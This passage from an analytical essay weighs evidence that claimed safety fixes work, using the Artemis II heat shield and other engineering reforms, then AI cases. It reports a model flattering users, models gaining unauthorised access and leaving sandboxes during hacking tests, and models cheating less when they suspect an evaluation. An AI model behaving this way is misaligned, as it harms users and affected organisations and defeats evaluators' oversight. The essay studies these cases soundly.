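| RSV vaccine for infants | Partly | Only in animals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Shuttle safety office | Mostly | No | No | No | No | Yes |
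| DC-10 cargo door | Yes | Not adequately | No | No | No | Yes |

The two Comet rows make the most useful comparison because they involve the same aircraft and manufacturer, and the first changes came only months before the tank test. De Havilland made many modifications before anyone knew the cause, and none of them addressed it. Once engineers had reproduced the failure in the tank, they knew which part to change and could test the new one.

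Investigators soon knew how the DC-10's door had failed, but this was not enough to prevent another failure because the changes were voluntary and nobody outside the company made sure that each aircraft had them. The infant RSV trial, by contrast, had a safety board, a strict stopping rule and a regulator who remembered the reaction in the 1960s, but nobody fully understood that reaction and the only advance test was in animals.

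Fast feedback mostly limited the damage. Polio usually appeared within two weeks of a contaminated dose, so officials could recall Cutter's vaccine 15 days after licensing it. If paralysis had taken five years to develop, any faulty batches from other makers would have reached children too. Feedback from the Comet was also quick, but it came from crashes that killed everyone aboard until engineers tested a fuselage in a water tank.

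Lasting attention matters less when the fix is part of the product. An aircraft's oval windows keep their shape even after everyone who remembers the Comet crashes has retired. Polio vaccine needs continual care because any batch can go wrong. The government made the tests compulsory and gave a permanent office the job of enforcing them. NASA's safety office, by contrast, depended on money and support from the programmes it was supposed to check.

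These comparisons make sense, but six cases can't show that the features caused the outcomes. Someone who compares enough features will usually find one that seems to matter. If five features were unrelated to success, and each were present in half of all reforms, there would be a 44 percent chance that at least one of them matched the outcome in five or more of the six cases. The real chance is higher, because a person who already knows the outcome can count "mostly understood" as a yes or a no to fit it.

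The six cases also cannot show how often reforms work, because they were chosen for their outcomes. A random sample of old recommendations would avoid that selection bias, but it would have to be large. If independent checks cut the failure rate of reforms from 40 percent to 20 percent, researchers would need about 80 reforms with such checks and 80 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

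## A recent test: the Artemis II heat shield

In April 2026, four astronauts returned from a flight around the moon protected by a type of heat shield that had lost large chunks on its only earlier flight. A former astronaut had warned that NASA was repeating the mistakes behind Challenger and Columbia. NASA had answered that it understood the fault and could avoid it. Both sides had stated their expectations before the landing, so each side's claims can be checked against what happened.

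### The damage in 2022

NASA's Orion capsule returns from the moon at about 25,000 miles per hour. Its 16.5-foot-wide heat shield is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a resin that chars and wears away as it heats. The Apollo capsules also used Avcoat, but in a honeycomb of more than 360,000 small cells. Wattles reports in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* that NASA changed to blocks in 2015, largely because they were easier to make.

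The blocks first flew in late 2022 on Artemis I, which carried no crew. Orion landed safely, but charred material had broken away in 103 places, sometimes more than an inch deep. NASA said a crew would have been unharmed, since sensors had recorded no unusual heating inside the capsule.

Two years later NASA announced the cause. Hot Avcoat gives off gas, which has to escape through the charred layer. Orion had made a "skip entry", dipping into the atmosphere, rising again and then descending. This gave gas time to collect in blocks too dense to let it out, and the pressure cracked them. Engineers reproduced the problem in an arc jet, a machine that blasts samples with extremely hot gas. *Artemis II's last test* (Krishna, 2026) adds that the more permeable parts of the shield had not suffered the same loss.

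None of the experts Wattles interviewed disputed this explanation. They disagreed about whether NASA understood the process well enough to predict what would happen on the next flight.

### Keeping the shield and changing the path

The capsule for Artemis II already had its shield, none of which was permeable, compared with about 6 percent of the Artemis I shield. NASA had made that change before Artemis I flew, to make the bonds between the shield and the capsule easier to test. If NASA was right about the cause, the second shield would probably do worse than the first on the same path.

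NASA therefore kept the shield and changed Orion's path, so that it would descend more steeply and rise much less between its two dips. *Artemisa II* (Marín, 2026) says the change was meant to cut the shield's exposure to high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13. According to Ars Technica's *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026), it also cut the distance Orion could travel after entering the atmosphere from 4,800 to 1,775 nautical miles, which left less room to avoid bad weather. Scientific American reported that NASA had decided a redesign would take too long and an uncrewed test of the new path would cost too much.

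Paul Hill, a former NASA director of mission operations, led an independent review of the plan. He told Stahl (2026) in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* that he had expected to reject the plan, but that the engineers "had a better story".

By then NASA was claiming both that Artemis II would not repeat Artemis I, because of its new path, and that the agency itself had changed since it lost Challenger. Tracy Dillinger, who manages NASA's safety culture programme, said in January 2026 that the Challenger disaster had exposed "aspects of the agency which hopefully no longer exist".

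### Camarda's reply

Charles Camarda, a heat-shield researcher who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, rejected both claims. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda (2026) wrote that NASA was using "the same flawed thinking and crude analysis tools" as before the two shuttle accidents. One of these tools was a computer program that estimated when Avcoat would begin to crack. Engineers had calibrated it on samples four to six inches wide, and it could not predict how cracks grow, which determines whether a large chunk comes off.

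Camarda also argued that a new path "would do little" to stop the shield from breaking up, a claim the flight could test. He based it on a NASA chart indicating that about 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large chunks had come off Artemis I during the first four minutes of heating, before the skip could have mattered.

On 8 January 2026, NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, invited Camarda, fellow former astronaut Danny Olivas, and two journalists to a meeting about the shield. According to Camarda, Isaacman began by declaring the decision final, and neither Camarda nor the independent review team was allowed to present. Camarda called the meeting "a setup" in New York magazine's *A Manned NASA Rocket Is About to Take Off for the Moon* (2026). Isaacman said the meeting had reaffirmed his confidence in NASA's engineers.

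Olivas arrived with serious doubts and left persuaded. He accepted that the program could not predict crack growth, but its predictions had matched laboratory tests and it had correctly reproduced the conditions that cracked the first shield. NASA's analysis also showed that the structure underneath would survive long enough to protect the crew if a whole block came off. Stahl reports that both former astronauts appeared to accept the decision afterwards, but in late March Camarda was still saying the flight was too dangerous for a crew.

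Their estimates of the risk were closer than the argument suggests. Camarda put the chance of disaster between 1 in 20 and 1 in 50, somewhat worse than the shuttle's record of two losses in the 113 flights before his own. Ed Pope, a materials expert, gave a wider range of 1 in 5 to 1 in 50 and told Scientific American that the mission would probably succeed (*NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*). Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation, did not think the crew was in danger but called the risk "moderate". NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, expressed "high confidence" in the shield the day before the landing, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*.

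### What the safe return shows

Orion splashed down safely on 10 April. Fortune (2026) told the story of NASA's decision that day under the heading "It paid off".

The return alone is very weak evidence about the risk. Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that the chance of disaster was 1 in 20, the top of Camarda's range, or 1 in 1,000, an invented figure for a person who shared NASA's confidence. A safe return had a 95 percent chance in the first case and a 99.9 percent chance in the second. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that the higher risk was the true one:

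0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.999) = 0.487.

The safe return lowered the probability of the 1-in-20 risk from 50 percent to about 49 percent. If the higher risk had been Pope's 1 in 5, its probability would have fallen to 44 percent. Losing the capsule would have raised the probability of the 1-in-20 risk to 98 percent. Bringing it below 5 percent would take 59 safe returns in a row, but NASA plans to change the shield for the next mission.

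Camarda had told Wattles that the crew would probably get home, so their return does not contradict him. Artemis I also returned safely, with its heat shield damaged in 103 places, and shuttles landed safely for years with damaged O-rings or after losing foam.

### What the shield's condition shows

Ten days after the landing, NASA (2026) reported that the shield had lost much less char than the first one, in fewer and smaller pieces, which was consistent with the arc jet tests. By early September, Hill, speaking for NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, had put the number of damaged places at about nine. NASA (2026) announced on 15 October that further analysis had confirmed the early findings. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that the review counted nine damaged places, compared with 103 on the first shield, and that cracking and char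 loss had both fallen to about a tenth of their earlier level. Marín notes that the earlier wear around the capsule's separation bolts did not recur.

This is much stronger evidence than the safe return, because the two sides had expected different amounts of damage. Howard Hu, who manages the Orion programme, had told Krishna that the shield might lose some char but less than on Artemis I. Camarda had said that the new path would make little difference. By his percentages, roughly 41 to 46 of the 103 damaged places would have appeared again even if the new path had prevented every loss after the first four minutes and none before. The second shield's lower permeability should have made the damage worse, which also helps NASA's case.

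Suppose such a large fall in damage was 80 percent likely if NASA understood the fault well enough to avoid it, and 10 percent likely if it did not. Someone who was 50 percent confident beforehand that NASA understood it should now be 89 percent confident. If the 10 percent figure were 30 percent instead, they should still be 73 percent confident.

This also changes the estimated risk of flying the same shield on the same path again. If that risk is 1 in 1,000 when NASA understands the fault and 1 in 20 when it does not, the estimate before the flight was 2.55 percent. The safe return alone would have lowered it to 2.49 percent, but the shield's condition lowers it to about 0.6 percent.

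The comparison still rests on one flight of each kind, and the two shields may have differed in ways nobody has noticed. Marín describes both heating peaks on the new path as less marked, so the path may have reduced the early losses as well as the later ones. If so, Camarda was right about when the first shield broke up but wrong to infer that a different path would not help.

Hu's forecast of "less than Artemis I" was also easy to meet, because it would have been correct with either 9 damaged places or 60. The result therefore supports NASA's account of the cause more than it supports the program's ability to predict the amount of damage. A published forecast of between 5 and 15 places would have been a much harder test at no extra cost.

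Some of the original disagreement is unresolved. The flight did not test the claim that the structure underneath could survive the loss of a whole block, which had helped persuade Olivas. Camarda had also warned that moisture could open cracks deep in the uncharred Avcoat, where photographs of the surface would not show them. Technicians at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center began taking samples and X-raying the shield in August, which could reveal such cracks. That work was still underway in October.

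### Whether the decision was sound

Camarda's main fear before the landing was that NASA's leaders would take a safe flight as proof that they made decisions well. Olivas supported the flight but shared that concern. He told Wattles that "when we get lucky, sometimes we trade that for being good".

The inspections make luck a less likely explanation for the shield's performance, but they are much weaker evidence about how NASA reached its decision, because a bad process can approve a good fix. Suppose that fixes approved by a sound process work 95 percent of the time, and fixes approved by a process driven by the schedule work 70 percent of the time. Learning that the fix worked should raise someone's confidence that the process was sound from 50 percent to only 58 percent.

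How NASA handled the evidence and the objections is more informative. It delayed the launch twice in 2024, partly to collect more data, so the schedule did not override everything else. Olivas told Krishna that he could go anywhere, see anything and have independent tests done for him. That access is a clear improvement on the night before Challenger's launch, when nobody invited the safety staff to the teleconference.

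Other parts of the process are harder to defend. NASA redacted almost all of the independent team's report, so outsiders could not check its reasoning. Camarda, who was not on the team, says that its leader told members early on that the report would contain no dissenting opinions. If this second-hand account is right, the team's unanimity was weak evidence that its members agreed. Hill's later praise for the result was not fully independent, since his own team had endorsed the plan. But NASA has published side-by-side photographs of the two shields, so the evidence that damage fell doesn't depend on his word.

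Camarda also found a figure in the team's report showing that Avcoat had cracked and shed pieces in an arc jet test in 2019, three years before Artemis I. He says that when he raised it at the January meeting, Kshatriya replied, "Hindsight is 20/20." Hindsight does make some warnings look clearer than they were. But if engineers saw the failure in a test and did not pursue it, their response resembles how shuttle managers treated damaged O-rings and foam, and the success of Artemis II does not change that.

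The decision to carry a crew has to be judged on what NASA knew at launch. Someone who gave even odds to the two risks above would have put the chance of disaster at about 1 in 39 that day, and later inspections can't change that figure. The strongest evidence for the new path came from a flight that exposed four people to the danger, but an uncrewed flight could have produced the same evidence first. Whether an uncrewed flight would have been worth the money and delay depends on how much risk NASA should accept for such a mission.

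NASA will face a similar choice again. Its later shields will use more permeable Avcoat, which Hill expects to allow longer flights through the atmosphere without char loss. The good result from Artemis II will only partly apply to them, because the material and the path will be different. Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* reported in April that Artemis III would stay in Earth orbit in 2027 and moon landings would follow in 2028. Capsules return from Earth orbit more slowly than from the moon, so unless NASA adds an uncrewed test, the new shield's first return at full speed will also be on a crewed flight.

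## How both sides use the argument about AI

Both sides use the argument to set aside a track record that counts against them. AI companies say that new safeguards make their past failures a poor guide to the next release. People who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe say that it is unlike any earlier technology, so it is little comfort that humanity survived the others.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

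The ChatGPT update that reinforced users' delusions in spring 2025 had passed most of its checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training, the company scores a model's answers with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to earn higher scores. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked helpful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

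Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the few users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user responses, finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The trial with users was a poor check for sycophancy. Training had rewarded the model for pleasing users, and the trial measured whether users were pleased, so a sycophantic model was likely to pass. The testers' unease was better evidence, although it was only an impression. Similarly, sales planners' pessimistic changes to forecasts helped more often than their optimistic ones.

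OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to block a launch over issues such as deception or personality, even if the measurements looked good.

The sycophancy test closes a definite gap, and outsiders can run similar tests. The promise to block launches is harder to rely on, because testers raised concerns in April and OpenAI overruled them. The company's decision to cancel a release in 2026 is encouraging, but tests had found the problem in that case, so it doesn't show what the company would do if the tests looked good and only the experts were uneasy.

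A record of successful updates would be more convincing, but it would take a long time to build. OpenAI had made five major updates to this model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the withdrawn update was one of the five, the failure rate was 20 percent, the same as in the regulator's record, and OpenAI would need 14 good updates in a row to show that the rate had fallen. At five updates a year, that would take nearly three years, and AI companies usually replace a model sooner.

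### xAI's promises about Grok

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives with every conversation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

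xAI's statement, quoted by VentureBeat, admitted that whoever made the May change had circumvented an existing review process. The company promised to publish its system prompts, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to respond to incidents around the clock.

Two months later xAI released Grok 4, which soon had problems of its own. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Fortune (2025), when users asked Grok for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". The company also said that when users asked for Grok's opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the prompts and published the details, as it had promised in May. In January 2026 regulators in several countries took action over sexualised images of real people that users had made with Grok.

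Whether the May reforms failed depends on how one defines a repeat failure. The July problems and the January images both count if the definition covers any Grok output that xAI had to disown or restrict, and the July problems came within about two months of the reforms. Neither counts if the definition covers only unauthorised changes to the prompt because, by xAI's account, the July problems could occur without anyone evading a review, and the January images came from users' requests.

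The narrow definition is right for judging whether the new checks on employees work. The broad one is more useful to schools and government offices deciding whether to use Grok, because they will suffer the consequences whatever the cause. The new checks do little to reduce that wider risk if most of it comes from other causes. These incidents can't show how large the risk is, because nobody has counted the updates that caused no trouble.

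### Anthropic's restricted model

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

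On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), new safeguards pass certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, a version for approved users, has the same underlying model with looser safeguards.

This is a clearer claim than a promise of better reviews, because testers can send Fable 5 risky requests and see what happens. But the model still has the dangerous ability. The safeguard is like the sensor that shuts down an overheating battery, so confidence in it should depend on how well it performs in tests. Anthropic told Axios that both its own staff and outsiders had tried to defeat the safeguards before release. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not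 establish an upper limit on its ability. The results fitted the existing trend, but without an upper limit it is hard to estimate how much damage a failed safeguard would allow.

These safeguards also do little to stop the model from doing something its user never asked for. Anthropic said at the release that its automated tests had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5.

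In July, Mythos 5 went beyond its task while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing its hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. The incident shows that the model could behave much worse than the June statement suggested, though it is not evidence that the safeguards protecting Fable 5 fail, because testers had switched them off.

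In its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing what it and others had disclosed about behaviour in hacking tests. That is how a developer should respond to new evidence, but Anthropic didn't attach a number to either term, so outsiders can't tell how much its estimate changed.

The test setups had made failure possible. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An early search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four cases. A later search of about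 481 million found no others as serious. This makes the count more credible, but the case missed earlier shows that such counts can depend heavily on the search used.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of them only after it had tightened internet controls, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design. The DC-10, by contrast, kept flying while its modifications were still voluntary.

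### Tests that a model may recognise

By November Anthropic had much better results. It had tested its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain whatever runs inside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

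A fall this large would normally be strong evidence that the model had improved. But when AISI tested a pre-release version, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

If a bad model can recognise a test and behave well until it ends, it will pass just as a good one does. NASA's laboratory tests did not have this problem because samples of heat shield can't recognise a test, but cars can be programmed to. In 2015 American regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. Researchers had helped to expose this by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, but an AI model might learn to do something similar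 without anyone intending it.

In the worst case the effect could be very large. Suppose the model considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96 percent of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, the rate AISI found in a different test, and always behaved well in those scenarios. To produce the published misbehaviour rate of 3.1 percent, it would have had to misbehave in about 78 percent of the remaining scenarios (3.1 ÷ 4). The published rate is also compatible with a model that behaves just as well when it doesn't suspect an evaluation.

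There are good reasons to doubt the worst case. A model's reasoning can include the possibility that it is being tested without this affecting its behaviour. If that possibility comes up equally often during ordinary work, the model's behaviour in tests should be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The important measure is therefore how much its behaviour changes when its reasoning includes this possibility.

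Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of being tested was connected to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such cases in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts in an automated audit, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

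In a small outside experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) estimated the effect by giving models a task on which they tended to cheat and sometimes adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57 percent | 53 percent |
| Fable 5.2 | 34 percent | 7 percent |

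The newer model cheated less than the older one even without the line, so some of the improvement may be real. Adding the line cut the newer model's cheating to about a fifth of its previous rate but hardly affected the older model. If suspicion had reduced misbehaviour by the same factor in Anthropic's sandbox test, Mythos 5.2's rate without suspicion would be about 15 percent, far worse than 3.1 percent but still less than half of Mythos 5's 39 percent. This is a rough guess, since peralice used a single artificial task and calls the work very tentative.

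Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that makes this mistake in a test could also make it in real use, as Mythos 5 did in July.

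Bad behaviour in a test therefore deserves more weight than good behaviour in a test the model may have recognised. XenoSpectrum (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of training or because they recognised the evaluation. Watching models in real use would help settle this, as the road measurements did for Volkswagen. But AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

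In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed and often critical review, Mowshowitz (2026) still tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low. He objects most strongly to Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. He accepts a similar conclusion about biological weapons, but asks what test result would have led to a different one. Unless a developer answers that in advance, it can describe almost any modest rise as acceptable.

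### When the warning depends on AI being different

People who think fears about AI are exaggerated often point to earlier scares about new technology. In a 2023 public debate, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that AI was unprecedented because it might design and produce improved copies of itself. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, replied that people had said the same about computers decades earlier. He also mentioned old fears about writing, the printing press and trains.

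The usual reply is that none of those technologies could pursue goals of its own or outthink the people trying to control it, so having survived them is weak evidence that we will survive AI. This is also a "this time is different" argument, but here it is a reason for alarm.

The record of false alarms is less reassuring than it looks because it leaves out the technologies that proved dangerous, such as passenger airships. It can also include real problems that were fixed in time. Programmers spent years fixing the "millennium bug", a fault in how computers stored dates, and because little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people remember it as a false alarm.

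A clean record cannot rule out a modest risk. If 50 major technologies had each carried a 6 percent chance of global catastrophe, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of getting through all 50 without one. Hardly anyone thinks trains were that dangerous, mainly because nobody can describe a plausible way for them to end civilisation. Many AI researchers think they can describe one for AI, which is the most important difference between the two cases.

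### The charge that the warning cannot be refuted

Critics reply that defenders of this argument can adapt it to any evidence. If today's models are harmless, defenders can say the danger lies in future ones. If a practical obstacle would stop an AI from taking control, they can say a sufficiently intelligent one would find a way round it. Nobody has built such a system, so they can give it whatever properties would support their argument. Critics add that historians still disagree about the causes of events for which they have full archives, so predictions about an unprecedented machine, based mostly on reasoning, should be even less reliable.

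The charge is strongest against warnings that give no date and no intermediate signs. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years. Someone could prove that forecast wrong, but not until 2043. People who accuse the worriers of crying wolf rarely cite a specific prediction of catastrophe that has failed. That counts in the worriers' favour, but it is partly because they have made few predictions that anyone can check yet.

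One reply is that people have to reason abstractly when no close precedent exists. The fact that televisions and telephones did not replace human thinking is weak evidence about a machine built to replace it. This reply is fair, but it justifies uncertainty rather than confidence in any particular disaster.

A better reply is that parts of the warning can be tested on today's models. For example, people worried about AI have long argued that more capable models might learn to recognise tests and behave differently during them. The experiment on Fable 5.2 could have produced the opposite result, as it largely did for Fable 5.1.

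Such a result should still change the overall estimate only modestly. Suppose someone puts the chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe at 10 percent. They think models are 95 percent likely to learn to recognise tests if AI is that dangerous, and 70 percent likely if it is not. Finding out that models do learn this should raise their estimate to about 13 percent. The finding confirms one step in a long argument, and that step could be true even if the conclusion is false.

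A developer's claim can be just as hard to refute. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November. Investigators published their findings about Mythos 5 in October, after the company had replaced it with 5.1. If every new version made the evidence about the previous one irrelevant, no failure could count against the developer.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that AI is different in kind. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI a "normal technology", a term they also apply to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI's main effects to take decades.

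Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products. Invention can be fast while product development and adoption remain slow. Factories got little benefit from electricity until nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns and regulation to slow AI adoption further in areas where mistakes are dangerous.

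"AI as Normal Technology" uses the example of a program meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. The example supports the paper's claim that safety problems slow adoption, but it also supports critics who distrust developers' tests.

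"AI as Normal Technology" is open to the same questions as the warnings about AI. It offers a mechanism as well as a list of precedents, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they have tried to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. One of these, slow adoption in dangerous work, can be checked without waiting for a catastrophe. But they describe what they expect as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Someone could accept that median and still believe in a 5 percent chance of disaster, so the essay and the warnings conflict less than they seem to.

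The essay holds that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, but the July 2026 incident and Anthropic's four cases that year all happened during tests. None was a catastrophe, so this is a small correction. The essay also treats the speed of progress in AI methods as not directly relevant, on the grounds that adoption will be slow anyway. But Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI is making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. An AI company can adopt its own models without waiting for hospitals or regulators, so if the danger came from that use, slow adoption elsewhere would give less protection.

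### The same tests for both

The questions that a regulator would ask about a new safeguard also apply to the claim that AI is uniquely dangerous.

| Question | "New safeguards make this release different" | "AI is unlike any earlier technology" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the difference specific? | Yes for rerouting risky requests, less so for a promise to heed testers | Yes for recognising tests, much less so for unlimited intelligence |
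| Did the earlier cases lack it? | Not always, since xAI already had a review process | Mostly, though Volkswagen's cars also recognised tests |
| Can outsiders check it? | Often, if the company gives them access | Partly in today's models, not yet in future ones |
| Is it clear what would count against it? | Seldom | Seldom |

Larger changes to an estimate also need stronger evidence. A developer who wants to lower an estimated risk of failure from 20 percent to 1 percent needs evidence about 25 times as common among systems that succeed as among those that fail. Someone who raises their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 10 percent needs evidence about 110 times as likely if AI is that dangerous as if it is not. The regulator can estimate the first ratio by testing rebuilt versions of the systems that failed. No past technology has destroyed civilisation, so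 the ratio for AI has to come largely from argument, and reasonable people will estimate it very differently.

People on both sides should also be consistent about which past cases they discard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with earlier Claude models as a reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. If those models are similar enough to count in the company's favour, their failures count too. The report acknowledges that a model's tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make both the good and the bad parts of that record weaker evidence. Similarly, someone who says that AI is too different for the safe history of other technologies to matter can't then treat the Challenger disaster as proof that AI companies will fail. They can still use it as evidence about how organisations behave under pressure,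 because people run AI companies too, but then the safe history of other technologies is also evidence about how well people learn to control new ones.

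## How to decide while the dispute is open

People can agree on the probability that a new system will fail and still disagree about deploying it, because they weigh the harm from failure and the harm from delay differently. Two of a regulator's advisers might both put the risk that a new medical device will fail at 5 percent, but one is mainly concerned about the patients it would injure and the other about the patients who will go untreated if it stays off the market. More evidence about the device's reliability may never resolve their disagreement.

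A simple rule keeps the two disagreements apart. Deploy now only if

probability of failure × harm from a failure < cost of waiting.

Waiting deprives people of the system's benefits and exposes them to any harm from an older system they go on using. Suppose a year's wait would cost $10 million, and a failure would do $100 million of harm if patients can stop using the device, or $1 billion if it is an implant that surgeons can't easily remove. The regulator earlier calculated a risk of 18 percent when a developer has only announced new oversight and 5 percent when the system has also passed a demanding test.

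| Risk of failure | Expected harm, removable device | Expected harm, implant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $5 million: deploy | $50 million: wait |
| 18 percent | $18 million: wait | $180 million: wait |

For the removable device, the decision depends on which risk estimate is right, because the two fall on either side of the break-even point of 10 percent (the loss from waiting divided by the harm). For the implant, both estimates are above the break-even point of 1 percent, so she should wait whichever is right. A developer who wants to sell the implant might gain more by making it easier to remove than by arguing about the 18 percent.

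The rule treats a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 million. Many people would reject that, especially if the patients at risk are not the people who gain from an early launch.

### What waiting would buy

The rule overstates the value of waiting because it assumes that a delay would remove the whole risk. If nobody tests or fixes anything during the year, the risk at the end will be the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models this for AI, measuring the value of a month's delay by how much it lowers the total danger. In the model, delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime. Without that research, a slower pace only exposes people for longer to dangers that already exist. Even with steady research, delay can do harm if the danger builds up with time rather than with each advance in the technology.

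Suppose a removable device benefits the public by $40 million if it works, and the regulator's only evidence is the developer's announcement. If she approves such devices immediately, the average gain is about $15 million, after subtracting the harm from those that fail. If she tests them first and approves only those that pass, the average rises to about $26 million. The test is therefore worth about $11 million, barely more than the $10 million cost of a year's delay.

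A test helps a decision-maker only if at least one of its possible results would change what she does, so the same test is worth nothing for the implant. Even after a pass, the expected harm would be $47 million and the expected benefit $38 million, so she would reject the implant either way. If a second test caught bad implants independently of the first, the risk after two passes would be about 1 percent, and the pair of tests would be worth about $19 million.

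Irreversible harm is a further reason to wait. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, which is using a technology more widely and watching what happens. If a regulator waits and evidence of harm emerges next year, she can still withhold approval. If she has already approved something irreversible, the evidence comes too late to help. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open *option value*. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, because patients may die before a treatment is approved.

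The timing of a pause also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing AI development for safety research early or late. Early research protects more of the development that follows, but some of it may be out of date when stronger models arrive. Later research may be more productive because those models can help with it, but it cannot reduce the risks of development that has already happened. If research is equally productive at any time and never goes out of date, pausing early is better.

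### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Safety rules usually place it on the technology's proponent, who can produce test results more cheaply than anyone else, but the rules differ in what the proponent has to show.

The strictest of three well-known rules comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. As Salako and colleagues describe it, a developer can count past safe operation as evidence only if it came from an identical system in identical conditions. Under this rule, engineers could not have relied on the Ariane 4 record of the guidance unit that failed on Ariane 5. But Salako and colleagues say that small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, so the rule excludes evidence that is usually still relevant. People may have to keep using an older, more dangerous system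 while the developer collects new evidence.

French railway law requires a change to leave the system "at least equivalent" in safety to what it was before. This lets an operator use the old system's record, but it also ties the standard to that system. A dangerous railway can stay almost as dangerous, while the operator of a very safe one may have to give up a useful change because it slightly increases risk.

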